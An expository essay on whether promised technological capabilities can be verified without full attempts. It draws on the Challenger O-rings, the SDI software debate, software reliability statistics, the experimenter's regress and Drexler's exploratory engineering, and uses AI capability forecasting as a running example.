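# Whether a technology's promised capabilities can be verified without attempting to build them

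## What a claim about a future capability says, and what testing it means

A claim of future capability states that a system nobody has yet built will be able to do a specific thing at a specific level. Such claims precede most large technologies, and people usually have to decide whether to fund or regulate the system before it exists. For example, someone might claim that next year's leading AI model will complete, without help, a research project that takes a skilled person three weeks. That model can't be given the project yet, so what would count as checking the claim today?

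A sceptic could give the project to this year's model and see how far it gets. She could find out how long a project each successive model has managed, measured in the working time of a skilled person, and extend the trend by a year. She could use the formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used in training it to predict how the next model will perform. Or she could wait for the next model and give it the project. Only this last option is a full attempt, which means building the system, or carrying out the whole task, that the claim is about. The others are calculations or smaller tests. A smaller test is any test that is cheaper, safer or earlier than the full attempt and whose result people use to judge the claim. If the claim concerns something dangerous, the smaller test may be a proxy task, which is a safer or easier task that stands in for the dangerous one.

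People disagree about how much these substitutes can show. Some hold that only the full attempt can settle a claim about a future capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* takes this position on large software. Others think scale models and calculations from known physical laws can settle many such claims before anyone builds the technology. Still others think well-chosen smaller tests, including those that probe AI models for dangerous capabilities, can establish enough about a system for others to act on.

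### Five kinds of claim

The three-week claim looks like one statement and contains at least five, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the capability is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature rules it out. A single existing instance confirms this, and the research project has one, since human brains already do such work. A derivation from well-tested laws refutes it, as happens with perpetual-motion machines. But such a derivation can rest on a false premise. Engineers who wanted to guide a vehicle from inside a closed box, with no signal from outside, had to keep track of which way was down, although an accelerometer cannot tell gravity from the vehicle's own acceleration. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Guide for reading MacKenzie*, on Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, includes a question about how this problem went from a physical impossibility to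 a "technical difficulty". Engineers found a design that got round the objection, with no change in the laws of physics.

A stronger claim is that a known path leads to the technology, meaning that someone can list the steps from present technology to the promised one, and that engineers have already carried out steps of each kind. The list confirms the claim if every step holds up and it includes the work of joining the steps together. If no one knows how to take one of the steps, the claim is false until someone discovers how. For AI, the proposed path is often short (train a larger model in much the same way), and people disagree about whether it leads to the promised capability at all.

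A claim about performance is a claim that the system will reach a stated level on a stated task. Measurement can confirm or refute it once the system exists, but only if the person making the claim has fixed the terms. If the claim is that a model will complete a research project, the terms include which project, who judges whether it is complete, how many tries the model gets, and at what cost. Without these terms, almost any result is compatible with the claim, and its proponent can dismiss a failed test by saying that the sceptic chose the wrong project.

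A claim about reliability is a claim about how often a system succeeds. A model that finishes the project once in ten tries has shown that it can do the work, but it is still too unreliable to depend on. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, quotes a Pentagon official who made the same distinction between hitting a missile occasionally and hitting one routinely. Confirming a reliability claim takes many trials under varied conditions, and refuting it takes enough failures to show that the true success rate is lower than claimed.

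The last part of the claim is the date, which is confirmed if the capability arrives by then and refuted if it doesn't. If a model completes the project two years late, the forecast was wrong, but the capability was possible all along. A missed deadline is therefore only weak evidence against the rest of the claim.

Evidence carries over between these claims mostly in one direction. If a system performs reliably by the stated date, then it was physically possible and it reaches the promised performance, though this doesn't show that anyone knew the path beforehand, since inventors sometimes find things by accident. But a proof that nothing forbids a machine gives little reason to expect it by next year, and an impressive demonstration gives little reason to expect the machine to work every day. Many arguments about new technology go wrong because one side offers evidence of possibility and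 the other replies that nobody has shown reliability, even though both may be right.

### Confirming, refuting and bounding

Whether a test can confirm or refute a claim depends on the claim's form. One success confirms that a system can do a task at least once, but no finite number of failures strictly refutes this, because the next try might work. Likewise, no finite run of successes proves that a system never fails, though a single failure disproves it.

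Most useful tests only bound the claim, by showing that a system can do at least this much (a lower bound) or no more than this much (an upper bound). If this year's model completes a project that takes a person two days, two days is a lower bound on the longest project it can manage. If it then fails at a one-week project, that doesn't establish one week as an upper bound, because clumsy instructions or missing tools could have caused the failure. Any bound found this way applies to this year's model, and extending it to next year's requires a further premise about how models change.

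For reliability, the bound can be calculated directly. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the upper bound on the failure rate, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, after *n* trials without a failure. The bound is about 35 percent after seven such trials, and lowering it to 1 percent takes roughly 300. A higher bound can still be enough for a decision, since a buyer who can accept one failure in ten needs only about 30 trials without a failure.

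### Projection, and the O-rings of the space shuttle

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble the uses. The sociologist Trevor Pinch built a theory of testing around that assumption in 1993. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) summarises his view that tests are to technology what experiments are to science. People test a technology to learn how it will behave in use, and to do this they make a projection. A projection is an inference from behaviour in the test to behaviour in use, and it rests on a judgement that the test resembles the use.

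Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others, and someone has to decide which of these matter. Pinch, Malcolm Ashmore and Michael Mulkay had already made this point in a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), edited by Bijker and Law. They wrote that extending any test result to a wider setting requires assumptions that an opponent can always challenge. Supporters of manned bombers did this when they denied that missile tests on Pacific islands showed how missiles would work in a nuclear war. In a later book, quoted in UNC Charlotte's *The Naked Launch*, Pinch and Harry Collins reduced the matter to one question: "how similar is the test to the actual use?"

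Pinch sorted tests by when they happen. Prospective tests are done before a technology enters use, current tests while it is in use, and retrospective tests afterwards, to find out what went wrong. The space shuttle Challenger provides examples of all three. On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the crew of seven. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second as a backup.

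The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that the pressure of ignition would close the joint. In 1977 engineers tested the strength of the steel case by filling it with water and raising the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The steel was strong enough, but instruments at the joint showed its two sides bending apart by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the readings proved a serious problem, and they scheduled no further tests to settle the question. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, concluded from the same readings that leaving the design as it was would be "unacceptable".

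Three years later a review committee asked NASA for full-scale tests of the joint, including firings over a range of propellant temperatures. NASA replied that existing and scheduled tests had "sufficiently verified" it. These included seven static firings, in which a full-size motor burns while fixed to the ground. At a hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident in May 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked which test had shown that the joint would work. Robert Eudy, formerly chief engineer for the motor at Marshall, cited the seven development motors, which engineers had taken apart after firing and found no O-ring trouble. Another commissioner asked whether the motors had been fired horizontally, and they had. A shuttle's boosters stand upright at launch, and Ray testified that the segments sag under the weight of the propellant, more so when they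 lie on their side. Eudy also cited the Titan, an older rocket with a similar joint, but commissioners did not accept that either. One said that Titan's cases came back in pieces, while the shuttle's had to be recovered for reuse, and another added that the joint was different anyway.

The people in these exchanges mostly disagreed about whether a horizontal firing resembles a launch in every respect that matters. Hardly any of them disputed what had happened in the seven firings. Even if the resemblance holds, seven trials without a failure still leave open, by the formula above, a failure rate of about one motor in three.

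The flights themselves then served as current tests. After the second one, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 53 thousandths of an inch. The shuttle had landed safely, but the damage was a warning about the joint. On the eve of the last launch, when the dispute turned to the cold, Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol's management then reversed this advice while its engineers still objected. The Commission's report includes two plots of O-ring damage against temperature, one showing only the damaged flights and the other showing undamaged flights too. Readers need the second plot to see whether damage was more common in the cold, because they have to compare the damaged flights with the undamaged ones.

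After the Challenger accident, NASA measured how well O-rings spring back into shape and burned samples of joint material to trace the source of the black puffs of smoke seen early in the flight. Tests described in a U.S. House of Representatives report confirmed that rainwater in the joint would have frozen and that the ice could have pushed the second ring out of place. These retrospective tests also require projection, from the laboratory back to the conditions in Florida on the morning of the launch.

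Engineers can agree that a test is similar enough to real use and still be wrong. The joint opened under pressure regardless of what Thiokol thought of the water test. Marshall's managers were slow to change their minds, but after more tests in 1982 they accepted that the second ring no longer worked as a backup once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. That December they reclassified the joint as one without a full backup. People who disagree over whether a difference between test and use matters can often vary that one thing, such as the temperature or the motor's orientation, and see whether the result changes. They still have to judge whether the new test is similar enough to use, but that question is usually narrower and less contentious.

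Pinch's account also applies to full attempts. A full-size prototype, like each of the seven motors, is still a test article that engineers have built with unusual care and run under supervision on a day they chose. The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last were full attempts, and people still had to judge whether a launch on a cold morning would be enough like the earlier ones. So for any claim about what a system will do in general, the full attempt differs from a smaller test only in degree, because it leaves fewer differences between test and use to argue about. Projection is unnecessary only when the claim concerns a single deed. A claim that next year's model will complete one particular three-week project is settled if it completes that project, but a claim that it can do projects of that kind still requires a judgement of similarity.

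### When testing changes the use

The discussion so far has treated a technology's use as fixed and the test as an attempt to imitate it. Sims (1999), in *Concrete practices*, a study of an earthquake-engineering laboratory, argues instead that projection from test to use is in many cases better understood as a set of local practices through which testing changes the wider world in which people use the technology. Skilled people, physical objects and representations such as drawings move back and forth between the laboratory, the design office and the building site, linking them in a continuous "chain of practices". Earlier writers had held that projection depends mainly on a collective agreement that test and working conditions are alike in the ways that matter.

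Other earthquake research of the period shows how this can work. MIT Technology Review's *Concrete Left Standing* (1999) describes a team at the University of California at San Diego that used ten hydraulic jacks to shake a 60-percent-scale model of a five-storey building. The test was the culmination of ten years' work on prefabricated concrete structures by universities, industry and the National Science Foundation, so people who would have to use the result had helped produce it. The Los Angeles Times (1985) had earlier reported that tests in Japan pointed to a need for better design and workmanship, and that an engineer overseeing the American part of the tests expected parts of the building code to become stricter. If builders follow a code that came out of the tests, later buildings will resemble the tested ones more closely than earlier buildings did, in part because people acted on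 the results.

The same thing can happen without hardware. Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay's chapter concerns a budgeting scheme for hospital doctors that the administrator Iden Wickings tried in three districts of Britain's National Health Service from 1979. An official inquiry later recommended much wider use of such schemes, largely, it seems, because of his trials. Wickings was uneasy with the word "experiment". He told the sociologists that his team had been gradually learning the conditions under which the scheme was likely to succeed, which is useful to anyone who can create those conditions elsewhere. In *Put to the test*, Marres and Stark go further and propose studying tests more for what they generate than for what they resolve. They give the example of financial stress tests. One contributor to the same journal issue would judge these by the supervision they make possible, since the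 crisis they are supposed to predict has not happened.

Sims's account supplements Pinch's. A builder can copy the tested connections exactly and still face an earthquake unlike any in the laboratory. Gilbert Hegemier, one of the engineers in the Los Angeles Times report, compared the testing to switching on a radio, where nobody needs to try every station to know that the set works. That comparison relies on a judgement that the earthquakes are similar, which no building code can make true. Changing the use to match the test is also possible only for people who control the use. A company could make its test results a better guide to an AI model's performance by restricting the model to research projects like the ones it passed in testing, but it would then be giving up the broader claim about three-week projects in general.

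## The case that only the attempt can settle it

Missile defence is a hard case for anyone who hopes to check a claim with smaller tests, because the enemy decides when to fire, what to fire and which decoys to send, and will look for something the builders never tried. Unlike a company that can restrict an AI model to the kinds of work it passed in testing, the builders of a missile shield have no control over the attack. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued at length over whether anything short of the full attempt could show that a shield would work.

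In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), planned a network of satellites, radars and weapons that would spot Soviet missiles at launch, track their warheads among decoys in space, and destroy them in flight. Software would have to run most of the battle, because people could not react fast enough. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the panel that advised the SDI office on computing, resigned on June 28, 1985, and sent eight short essays with his letter. Journals soon reprinted them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

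Parnas had no general objection to weapons work. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and he kept politics out of the essays. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." This claim is about what anyone could know, so it would hold even if the software happened to be perfect.

### Why Parnas distrusted every available test

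The essays begin with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous equations describe a bridge, so a small change in load produces a small change in bending, and an engineer who has tested the bridge at ten tonnes and at twenty has learned something about fifteen. Tests of software don't support this kind of inference, because a program has an enormous number of separate states, and changing one digit of its input can send it down a path that no tester has tried. Testers can't try every path either. The computer scientist John Shore calculated that checking every sum an eight-digit calculator can do, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study Congress had ordered, used his figure to make the same point.

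Continuity lets an engineer infer from a few test points how a system will behave at all the points between them. Parnas drew the contrast between physical systems and software a little too sharply, since a steel column can buckle without warning and most programs treat large classes of inputs alike. But a software tester has to judge which inputs belong to the same class, and passing every test won't reveal a mistake in that judgement.

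Programmers cope with size by dividing a program into small parts, and Parnas agreed that they can analyse a well-made part completely. Problems arise when the parts interact. He mentioned an early space shuttle launch, and the Office of Technology Assessment described one such failure in detail. Four identical computers ran the same flight program and voted on critical calculations, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. About 20 minutes before lift-off, the backup could not synchronise with the other four, and NASA postponed the flight. The fault came from adding the backup, which was meant to protect the flight from software faults. A missile shield would have had many more such connections, because most of its sensors and weapons would have needed large programs of their own, which their makers could have changed independently.

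Armed forces usually find faults like these through use. Even a minor change to aircraft software, Parnas wrote, is tested on the ground and then in flights under near-battle conditions, and some faults still appear only in combat. Programmers then make repairs on the spot. The Navy had flown programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for such repairs. The designers also could not know beforehand how the enemy's warheads and decoys would behave, or which of their own satellites and communication links would survive the opening minutes. Nor could they work out the heaviest load the computers would face, a figure that programmers normally build into any program with strict deadlines.

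A mathematical proof that the program is correct would remove the need to test it in a staged war, but Parnas had two objections. The first was that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. This objection has weakened, because computer scientists have since proved much larger programs correct, including the core of an operating system. The second, which still holds, is that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and no one could write a trustworthy specification for countering an attack whose features the enemy would choose.

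Parnas also thought that some of the necessary knowledge would not exist until people had built something similar. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild a Navy program by the methods that academics recommended. They expected it to take two to four years, but the work was still going on in 1985. The methods were harder to apply when the designers had not built a system of the same kind before. They overlooked hard decisions, and they often could not say what a system ought to do until they had one to try. Harry Collins, Pinch's co-author, had seen the same thing in physics laboratories in the early 1970s. Groups that tried to build a new kind of gas laser from published papers alone failed, and those that succeeded had personal contact with someone who had already built one.

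The argument from know-how supports a weaker conclusion than the others do. It shows that builders need experience with similar systems, which they can get from a series of smaller projects. The Office of Technology Assessment traced missile defence back through such a series to the anti-aircraft gun directors of the Second World War, with each system a modest change from the one before. But the later systems attacked warheads near the end of their flight. Nobody had built a defence that attacked missiles as they rose, so the designers of that part of SDI had no such experience.

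### What two official reviews concluded

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment reached a conclusion close to Parnas's, in milder words. It found a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of expected performance, so a shield designed to stop 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 or fewer. The study's advisory panel included both Parnas and a scientist who had become chief scientist of the SDI office by the time the study appeared.

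The study compared SDI with large systems that people do trust. Most of these had been in heavy use for years, in predictable surroundings, where a failure did little harm. Their requirements were stable, and their designers had learned from earlier versions. SDI had none of these advantages. Simulation would help, but engineers normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events. For SDI, the real event would have been a nuclear war in which the enemy used countermeasures that the designers could only guess at.

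Officials at the SDI office disagreed, saying that adequate tests would be possible and that the military had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence without fully testing either. Minuteman is a weak precedent, since no one has ever fired one in war. AEGIS is a better one because its ships have since shot down missiles in combat, although they faced far smaller attacks than SDI was meant to stop and their crews had years at sea to find faults.

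The Office of Technology Assessment also recorded a middle position held by some software developers. They would have started building the shield in phases, tested each phase as realistically as possible, and abandoned the project if they could not show that the result was trustworthy. This would have tested whether the shield could be built, but not how it would perform in a war, and the country would have had to pay for other options in the meantime in case the project failed.

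Two years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the plans for the system's first phase. According to GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990), nobody could demonstrate this phase outside an actual missile attack, so much of the evidence would have to come from computer models. The system would have about 35 minutes to find and destroy its targets among hundreds of thousands of decoys, and some estimates put its software at 40 to 100 million lines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted tests of the components, and limits on nuclear testing made it hard to learn how they would behave amid nuclear explosions.

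GAO still wanted the system tested, and complained that the SDI office had put off the best test available, which would run real hardware and software with a human commander in real time against a simulated attack. The office now planned to rely on software models of each component until after 1993, when the President was due to decide on deployment. The design was also still changing. In January 1990 the office had added Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors that would orbit the earth and find targets largely on their own, so much of the earlier simulation work described a system the office no longer intended to build. GAO advised Congress to withhold money for full-scale development until the design was stable and the combined test had shown that the system worked. The United States never deployed the first phase, so the full attempt never took place.

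### McCarthy's reply

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought the critics had overreached. His draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), argues that no law of computer science rules out a reliable program that nobody can test under wartime conditions. Many programs contain parts for emergencies that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. Programmers can make those parts reliable by testing them in simulated environments more demanding than anything they expect in reality, and by proving parts of the program correct and having a computer check the proofs.

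McCarthy's main example was the telephone network. He wrote that AT&T's electronic switching program was about as long as the 10 million instructions a government panel had estimated for SDI, and that it worked when AT&T turned it on, although no one had ever tested it from end to end. The comparison was loose, since *Statement on SDI* (1985), a shorter draft he wrote in August, puts the switching program at close to 50 million lines.

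McCarthy was right about the law, but Parnas had not cited one; he had based his case on features peculiar to SDI. A reliable program for the shield may well have been possible, but McCarthy also needed to show that people could have good reason to trust it on first use, and the telephone network does not show that. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted a letter to Congress from people who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems. They wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, and the network's software has about one error in every thousand lines when first installed, despite rigorous tests. Telephone engineers can tolerate this because they can take a faulty switching centre out of service and reroute the calls, with no enemy trying to destroy the network in the meantime.

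McCarthy made a better point in *Computing for SDI*: "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." The Soviet Union could not stage a war to test the shield either, so its planners would have had to allow for the chance that it worked. By 1988 the SDI office was describing the first phase's purpose in much the same way, as making Soviet planners less confident about the outcome of an attack. That claim needs far less evidence than Reagan's claim that the shield would make missiles obsolete, which Parnas had set out to answer.

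Later, in an article for The New Atlantis, a programmer with nearly fifty years' experience blamed faulty software on customers who will not pay for anything better. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost close to $2,000 instead of about $200, and argued that a government defending itself against nuclear weapons could afford the difference. Money does buy better software, but he also wrote that software becomes dependable "once some real-world experience is acquired", and that each revision makes it like an unreleased product again. The owners of a missile shield would have to keep revising its software as the enemy's weapons changed, and the software would still be untested in a real attack.

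The problem has returned with Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The plan includes interceptors in orbit and is meant to defend against major powers as well as smaller states. Engineers can fire interceptors at a few target missiles and simulate anything larger, much as they could in 1990. The live tests come fairly close to an actual attack by a small state with a handful of missiles. As of 2026, engineers still cannot stage a large Russian or Chinese attack, so they have to rely on simulation to judge whether the shield could stop one.

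### How long a test without failures must run

Suppose that engineers could stage the use as often as they liked. They would still need an enormous amount of testing to support a claim of very high reliability. For a system that runs continuously, such as the computer that controls an airliner, the natural measure is the failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the chance of running for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 5 percent, as before, gives the upper bound on the rate:

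e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = (ln 20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

To support a claimed average time between failures, a test must run without failure for about three times that long. Aviation regulators commonly ask that the worst failures of an airliner's systems occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Running ten thousand copies at once would cut this to 34 years, if nobody changed the software during that time. A single failure during the test would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*, where *T* is the total test time.

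Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because they require far too much testing. They found the same problem with models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

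The same model shows how much confidence a shorter test justifies. Someone who starts out regarding every failure rate as equally likely should, after *T* hours without a failure, give the system a probability of *T*/(*T* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. After a year without a failure, they should give it a 50% chance of surviving the next year.

The formula assumes that failures occur at random. But a program fails on particular inputs, and it will fail again each time it meets them in the same state, so the formula works only if testers draw inputs at random, in the proportions that real use will bring. An enemy who picks inputs to cause a failure breaks that assumption. SDI's builders also could not test even a claim of one failure in ten, let alone one in a billion, because that would take about 30 staged attacks and they could not stage one.

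Building the aircraft does not quickly settle such a claim either. Airlines carry passengers on a new model long before the fleet has flown 3 billion hours, so regulators must rely partly on analysis of the design and on the record of similar aircraft. If only trials count as evidence, nobody can settle the claim until many years after the aircraft enters service.

### Abilities that developers find after training

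AI models support the view in another way. Engineers design a missile's guidance system for a stated task and then measure how well it performs, whereas AI developers train a model on large amounts of data, without programming its abilities one by one, and then look for what it can do. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Financial Times about predicting a coming model's abilities, "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us." *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes this remark to support a stronger claim, that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then.

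This makes AI different from a technology such as molecular manufacturing, the proposal to build objects atom by atom, whose proponents can offer a design for others to check against known physics. Before training, an AI model has no comparable design that someone could read to see whether it will complete a three-week research project. But Altman's remark is evidence about one company's foresight in 2023, and it doesn't establish how much developers can predict from scaling laws, the formulas fitted to the performance of earlier models.

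A full attempt is at least practical for an ordinary task, because the company will probably train the model anyway and can then give it the task. But training alone does not complete the attempt. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators may wrongly conclude that a model lacks abilities they failed to draw out.

### When the attempt fails

Success at the three-week project would show that the model can do it, but failure may only show that people ran the attempt badly. On December 8, 1903, Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River at launch, for the second time in about two months. The Wright brothers flew nine days later, so Langley's failures had not shown that powered flight was impossible.

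Some attempts fail before they test the promised capability. In July 2000 the United States spent $100 million on a missile-defence test in which an interceptor was supposed to tell a warhead from a decoy. The interceptor's rocket malfunctioned and the decoy did not deploy, so the test gave no information about whether the interceptor could tell them apart.

How much a failure should count depends on how likely it is that the attempt was competent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a capability is attainable, and assumes that a competent attempt would succeed if it is. If she is 90 percent sure that the attempt was competent, a failure should lower her estimate from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If she is only 30 percent sure, it should lower her estimate to about 41 percent. Two people who judge the attempt differently can therefore reasonably disagree about what the same failure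 means.

Often the only sign of a competent attempt is that it succeeded. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. His main example was a dispute over gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other laboratories built detectors and found nothing. Physicists could conclude that Weber was wrong or that the other detectors were poor. To know which detectors were good, they had to know whether there were waves of that strength to find, and to know that, they needed a good detector. Collins argued that experiments alone could not settle the dispute, and that physicists ended it partly on other grounds, such as how much they trusted a particular laboratory.

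The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists had better reasons than that. They had fed pulses of known energy into the detectors, and the critics' methods of analysis picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. This is a good reason to trust the critics, but like any projection it relies on judging two things to be similar, in this case the pulses and gravitational waves, and Weber disputed that they were.

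The regress is much weaker when people can recognise success without relying on the apparatus in question. The laboratories that failed to build the gas laser knew they had failed, because a working one produces a powerful beam. They also knew the fault was theirs, because other laboratories had working lasers. The builders of a wholly new technology have only the first of these advantages. When a model fails at the three-week project, everyone can see that the project is unfinished, but if no model has ever completed one like it, nobody can compare the attempt with a successful one to find out what went wrong.

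When a model fails a long project, testers can check whether the set-up was at fault by giving it a shorter project that it has completed before, with the same tools and instructions. If it fails the short project too, the problem is probably the set-up. If it completes the short project, its failure at the long one is better evidence that it lacks the ability, although the long project may need tools that the short one does not. So even people who accept only the full attempt as proof will need smaller tests to interpret a failed attempt.

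## The case for calculation and scale models

Parnas's argument relied on two features of the missile shield. No continuous equation describes its software, and an enemy would choose its inputs. Many technologies have neither feature. Physicists long ago tested the equations that describe a rocket or a ship's hull, and nobody is searching for an input that will make it fail. Some people hold that engineers can calculate what such a machine will do, or measure it on a small copy, before anyone builds the real one.

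### Refuting a claim without a prototype

Calculation is most powerful when it shows that a claim is false. Suppose an inventor promises an engine that takes heat from water at 100 degrees Celsius, releases what it can't use into a river at 20 degrees, and turns 40 percent of the heat into work. By the second law of thermodynamics, an engine running between two temperatures can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Here the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 percent, so the claim is false whatever the engine's design. Similarly, the conservation of energy rules out a machine that delivers power forever without taking in energy.

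The laws of thermodynamics rule out all perpetual motion machines, including those nobody has tried to build. No number of failed prototypes could establish that. The US Patent and Trademark Office seldom asks for a working model of an invention, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion, which leaves the work of building one to the person who disputes the laws.

Expert pessimism can be mistaken for a refutation of this kind. Chris Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, gives the example of Lord Kelvin, a founder of thermodynamics, who was wrong about heavier-than-air flight. Kelvin was predicting what engineers would manage to do. No conservation law supported his view, since birds are heavier than air and fly. Anyone who hears that a technology is impossible can ask which law it breaks and by how much, as with the engine's 40 percent against a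 limit of 21 percent.

### Designs for machines that nobody can build yet

Supporting a claim by calculation is harder, because the designer has to think of everything that might stop the machine from working. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler called his approach exploratory engineering. It involves designing a machine that present factories can't make, then using established physics to work out what it could do if someone built it.

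Drexler set strict rules for this work in *Nanosystems* (1992). In a passage that Phoenix quotes, he rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those that are known or that accepted physical models describe. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, adds that designs should be simple, have conservative margins, and not depend on physics as new as the theory of wormholes or on discoveries still to come, such as a good theory of long-range weather.

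The margins are there to absorb error. If calculations put the strength of a part somewhere between 50 and 100 units, the designer assumes 25. If the calculations show that the machine would still work, later engineers with better materials and cleverer designs should be able to do at least as well. The calculated performance is therefore a lower bound. Drexler described the aim as finding "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices".

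An ordinary engineer needs a design that a factory can make at a price someone will pay. An exploratory engineer needs only one workable design to show that a capability is possible, so they can ignore the price and choose a machine that is oversized, slow and wasteful, provided it is easy to analyse. This freedom means the method can't show when anyone will build the machine, or whether they will want to. Szabo drew the same distinction between what *can* happen and what *will*. The abstract of the Oxford Martin School lecture *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013) makes a similarly modest claim, that such methods can answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions".

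Rockets are the standard example of success. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an article on exploring space with rockets. It relied on an equation that follows from the conservation of momentum:

Δ*v* = *v*_e ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed a rocket gains, *v*_e is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Kerosene burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 3.3 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start about 17 times as heavy as it ends. Propellant makes up 94 percent of that starting mass, leaving only 6 percent for tanks, engines and cargo. Dropping empty tanks on the way up makes reaching orbit much easier. If two stages each supply half the speed, each must start only about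 four times as heavy as it ends, counting whatever it carries as part of its mass.

Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler's account of early rocket engineers. They lacked the metalworking and experience to build a large rocket, but they understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures, so they were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's article.

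The equation did not show engineers how to steer a rocket or keep its engine from melting, which they learned through many failures. In December 1957 the rocket in the first American attempt to launch a satellite rose about four feet, fell back and exploded. Even without Sputnik, nobody had to conclude that orbit was impossible, because the calculation had already shown that such a failure was a fault in the particular rocket. A sound calculation can thus provide a reason, independent of the apparatus, to think that success is possible, which was missing in the disputes over failed attempts.

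### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler hoped to do for manufacturing what Tsiolkovsky had done for spaceflight. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), he proposed that people who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machines that would place reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. *Nanosystems* analysed factories that would work this way on a large scale, by moving molecules mechanically to chosen sites.

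Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule C₆₀, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. A chemical reaction involves all the atoms around it, so he thought a machine would need many tiny fingers to control them at once. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

Drexler and Smalley argued the matter in public in 2003, and *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) reprinted the exchange. Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule against a chosen site, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, already work without fingers. Smalley replied that such biological machinery works in water and can't make things like steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler complained, in a line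 quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that a "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility was holding back American work.

Smalley argued that one way of building the machines would fail, which leaves other ways open, and he named no law of nature that the machines would break. But he was right to question the chemistry, because calculating that one reaction will work doesn't show that a tool can carry out a long series of different reactions without the wrong atoms bonding.

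Congress had meanwhile asked for an official view, which the National Research Council gave in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee found that Drexler's technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge. It compared them to Tsiolkovsky's article and to studies of space elevators, cables reaching into orbit that would need a material nobody had made. But it held that the error rates, speed and thermodynamic efficiency such factories could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", mainly because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally.

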